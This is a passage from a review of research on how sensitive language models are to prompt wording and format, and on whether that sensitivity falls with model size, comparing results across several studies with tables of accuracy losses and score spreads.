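with an $R^2$ of 0.70. Instructions with higher average grades thus tended to have steadier ones.

This link is partly arithmetic. If ten versions of an instruction score 93 and one scores 40, that failure lowers the average from 93 to 88 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 15. When most scores are high, anything that causes occasional failures will both lower the average and increase the spread.

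Some of the variants also went beyond rewording the request by adding irrelevant background, vague terms such as "roughly", or typing errors. A lower grade for an answer to a vaguer request doesn't necessarily indicate prompt sensitivity.

Xie and colleagues found that the instructions with high, steady grades contained more technical terms and explicit directions. They then built a tool that adds such language to prompts, for example by changing "fix the code" to "debug the implementation based on syntax standards". On code generation, the tool reduced the standard deviation of the grades by 40.7% without lowering their average. This suggests that clearer requests produce steadier answers.

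If larger models fail less often on the same instructions, the same link would make their grades steadier. Users would benefit, but the steadiness could come entirely from better performance, without the models getting any better at ignoring irrelevant changes. The study covers only one model, so it can't test this.

### Format and wording don't follow clearly different trends

The POSIX results for Llama-2 on MMLU are an exception, in that sensitivity to wording fell with model size but sensitivity to format did not.

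Qin and colleagues found that sensitivity to both wording and format changes fell with model size, but OLMo became more sensitive to both on MMLU. The table also shows mixed results among studies of wording alone and among studies of format alone.

The studies may disagree because categories such as "format" are too broad. Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B on 31 tasks with 500 layouts each, to see which layout elements had a clear effect on their own. The separator after a label made a strong difference on 22% of tasks, and the numbering style of the options on 10%. Capitalization made no strong difference on any task. Su and colleagues changed only the character between solved examples, whereas Qin and colleagues changed capitals, colons and the mark after each option letter. Both studies changed the format, but there is little reason to expect them to find the same trend. Studies also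 test different numbers of formats, and testing more tends to widen the spread.

A single unusual change can dominate a result. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the text on AG News and SST-2, accuracy fell for all five models they examined in detail, by 6 to 47 points. On the two reasoning benchmarks, the same change had an effect of at most about 6 points in either direction. These are the losses on the first two:

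| Model | Loss on AG News | Loss on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.1 points | 22.2 points |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 34.4 points | 6.1 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.9 points | 43.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 32.3 points | 45.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.2 points | 6.5 points |

On AG News, one edit hurt the two 7B models less than the three smaller ones. This may be why AG News was the only benchmark in the study where larger models tended to have smaller spreads. There is no such pattern on SST-2. The apparent effect of size therefore depends partly on how models handle one edit on one task.

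### Differences between families can hide the effect of size

Karmakar and Chatterjee published spreads that can be used to compare the effect of model size with the effect of model family. Four of their models have 3.1 to 4.0 billion parameters and come from four developers. The middle column below shows the average absolute difference in spread between two of these models. The last column shows the average absolute difference in spread between the smaller and larger versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

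| Benchmark | Different families, similar size | Same family, different size |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 24.5 points | 9.9 points |
| MNLI | 21.0 points | 9.3 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.9 points | 6.7 points |
| AG News | 12.5 points | 17.5 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.0 points | 4.8 points |

On three of the five benchmarks, changing the model family made more than twice as much difference as changing the size. Size mattered more only on AG News, mainly because Qwen's spread fell from 61.0 points at 3B to 23.6 at 7B. These averages are rough because there are so few models. The larger versions also have only about two and a half to four times as many parameters as the smaller ones, so a wider range of sizes might show a stronger effect.

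The IPS results cover a wider range. In the six model series that Qin and colleagues used to study size, IPS fell by 0.02 to 0.08 each time the parameter count doubled, or about 0.05 on average. But among six of their instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two models chosen at random differed by 0.14 on average. At the average rate of decline, a model would need about six times as many parameters for its IPS to fall by that much.

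This helps explain why studies with narrow size ranges often find no trend. Llama-2-13B is less than twice the size of Llama-2-7B, so the expected fall in IPS is only about a third of the typical difference between two models of the same size. A small difference in tuning could easily cancel that fall. Studies that pool model families need more than the ten models in Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit to detect a moderate trend reliably.

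The calculation doesn't explain every negative result. Su et al., Cao et al. and Zhuo et al. all compared models from the same family that differed about nine- or tenfold in size. If accuracy behaved like IPS, most of those comparisons should have shown a gain.

### How much of the conflict remains?

Seleznyov and colleagues tested the same models and prompt layouts under two scoring rules, and the larger models had an advantage under only one of them. The choice of scoring rule alone can therefore change the conclusion about model size, at least for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

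Zhuo and colleagues also kept the prompts, measure and scoring the same, yet PSS fell with size in Llama 3 but not in Qwen1.5. The difference must come from the models, either from their training or from how difficult the questions were for them.

Llama-2-chat is the hardest case to explain, because three studies tested it and reached different results. Its IPS is 15% lower at 70B than at 7B, and Zhou and colleagues found that the 70B version was the most stable of the LLaMA models. But in Cao and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation was about 34% of its limit at both sizes. Neither the choice of model family nor the range of sizes can explain this disagreement. The kind of prompt change probably can't either, since Qin and colleagues also found a gain for paraphrases, mostly using Llama-2.

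The type of task is a more likely explanation. Cao and colleagues graded open-ended responses, while Zhou and colleagues used questions with mostly checkable answers. Zhuo and colleagues also found no gain from size when a GPT-4 judge graded open-ended responses from Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. Larger models may be no steadier on open-ended requests, or noise in the judge's grades may hide a modest improvement.
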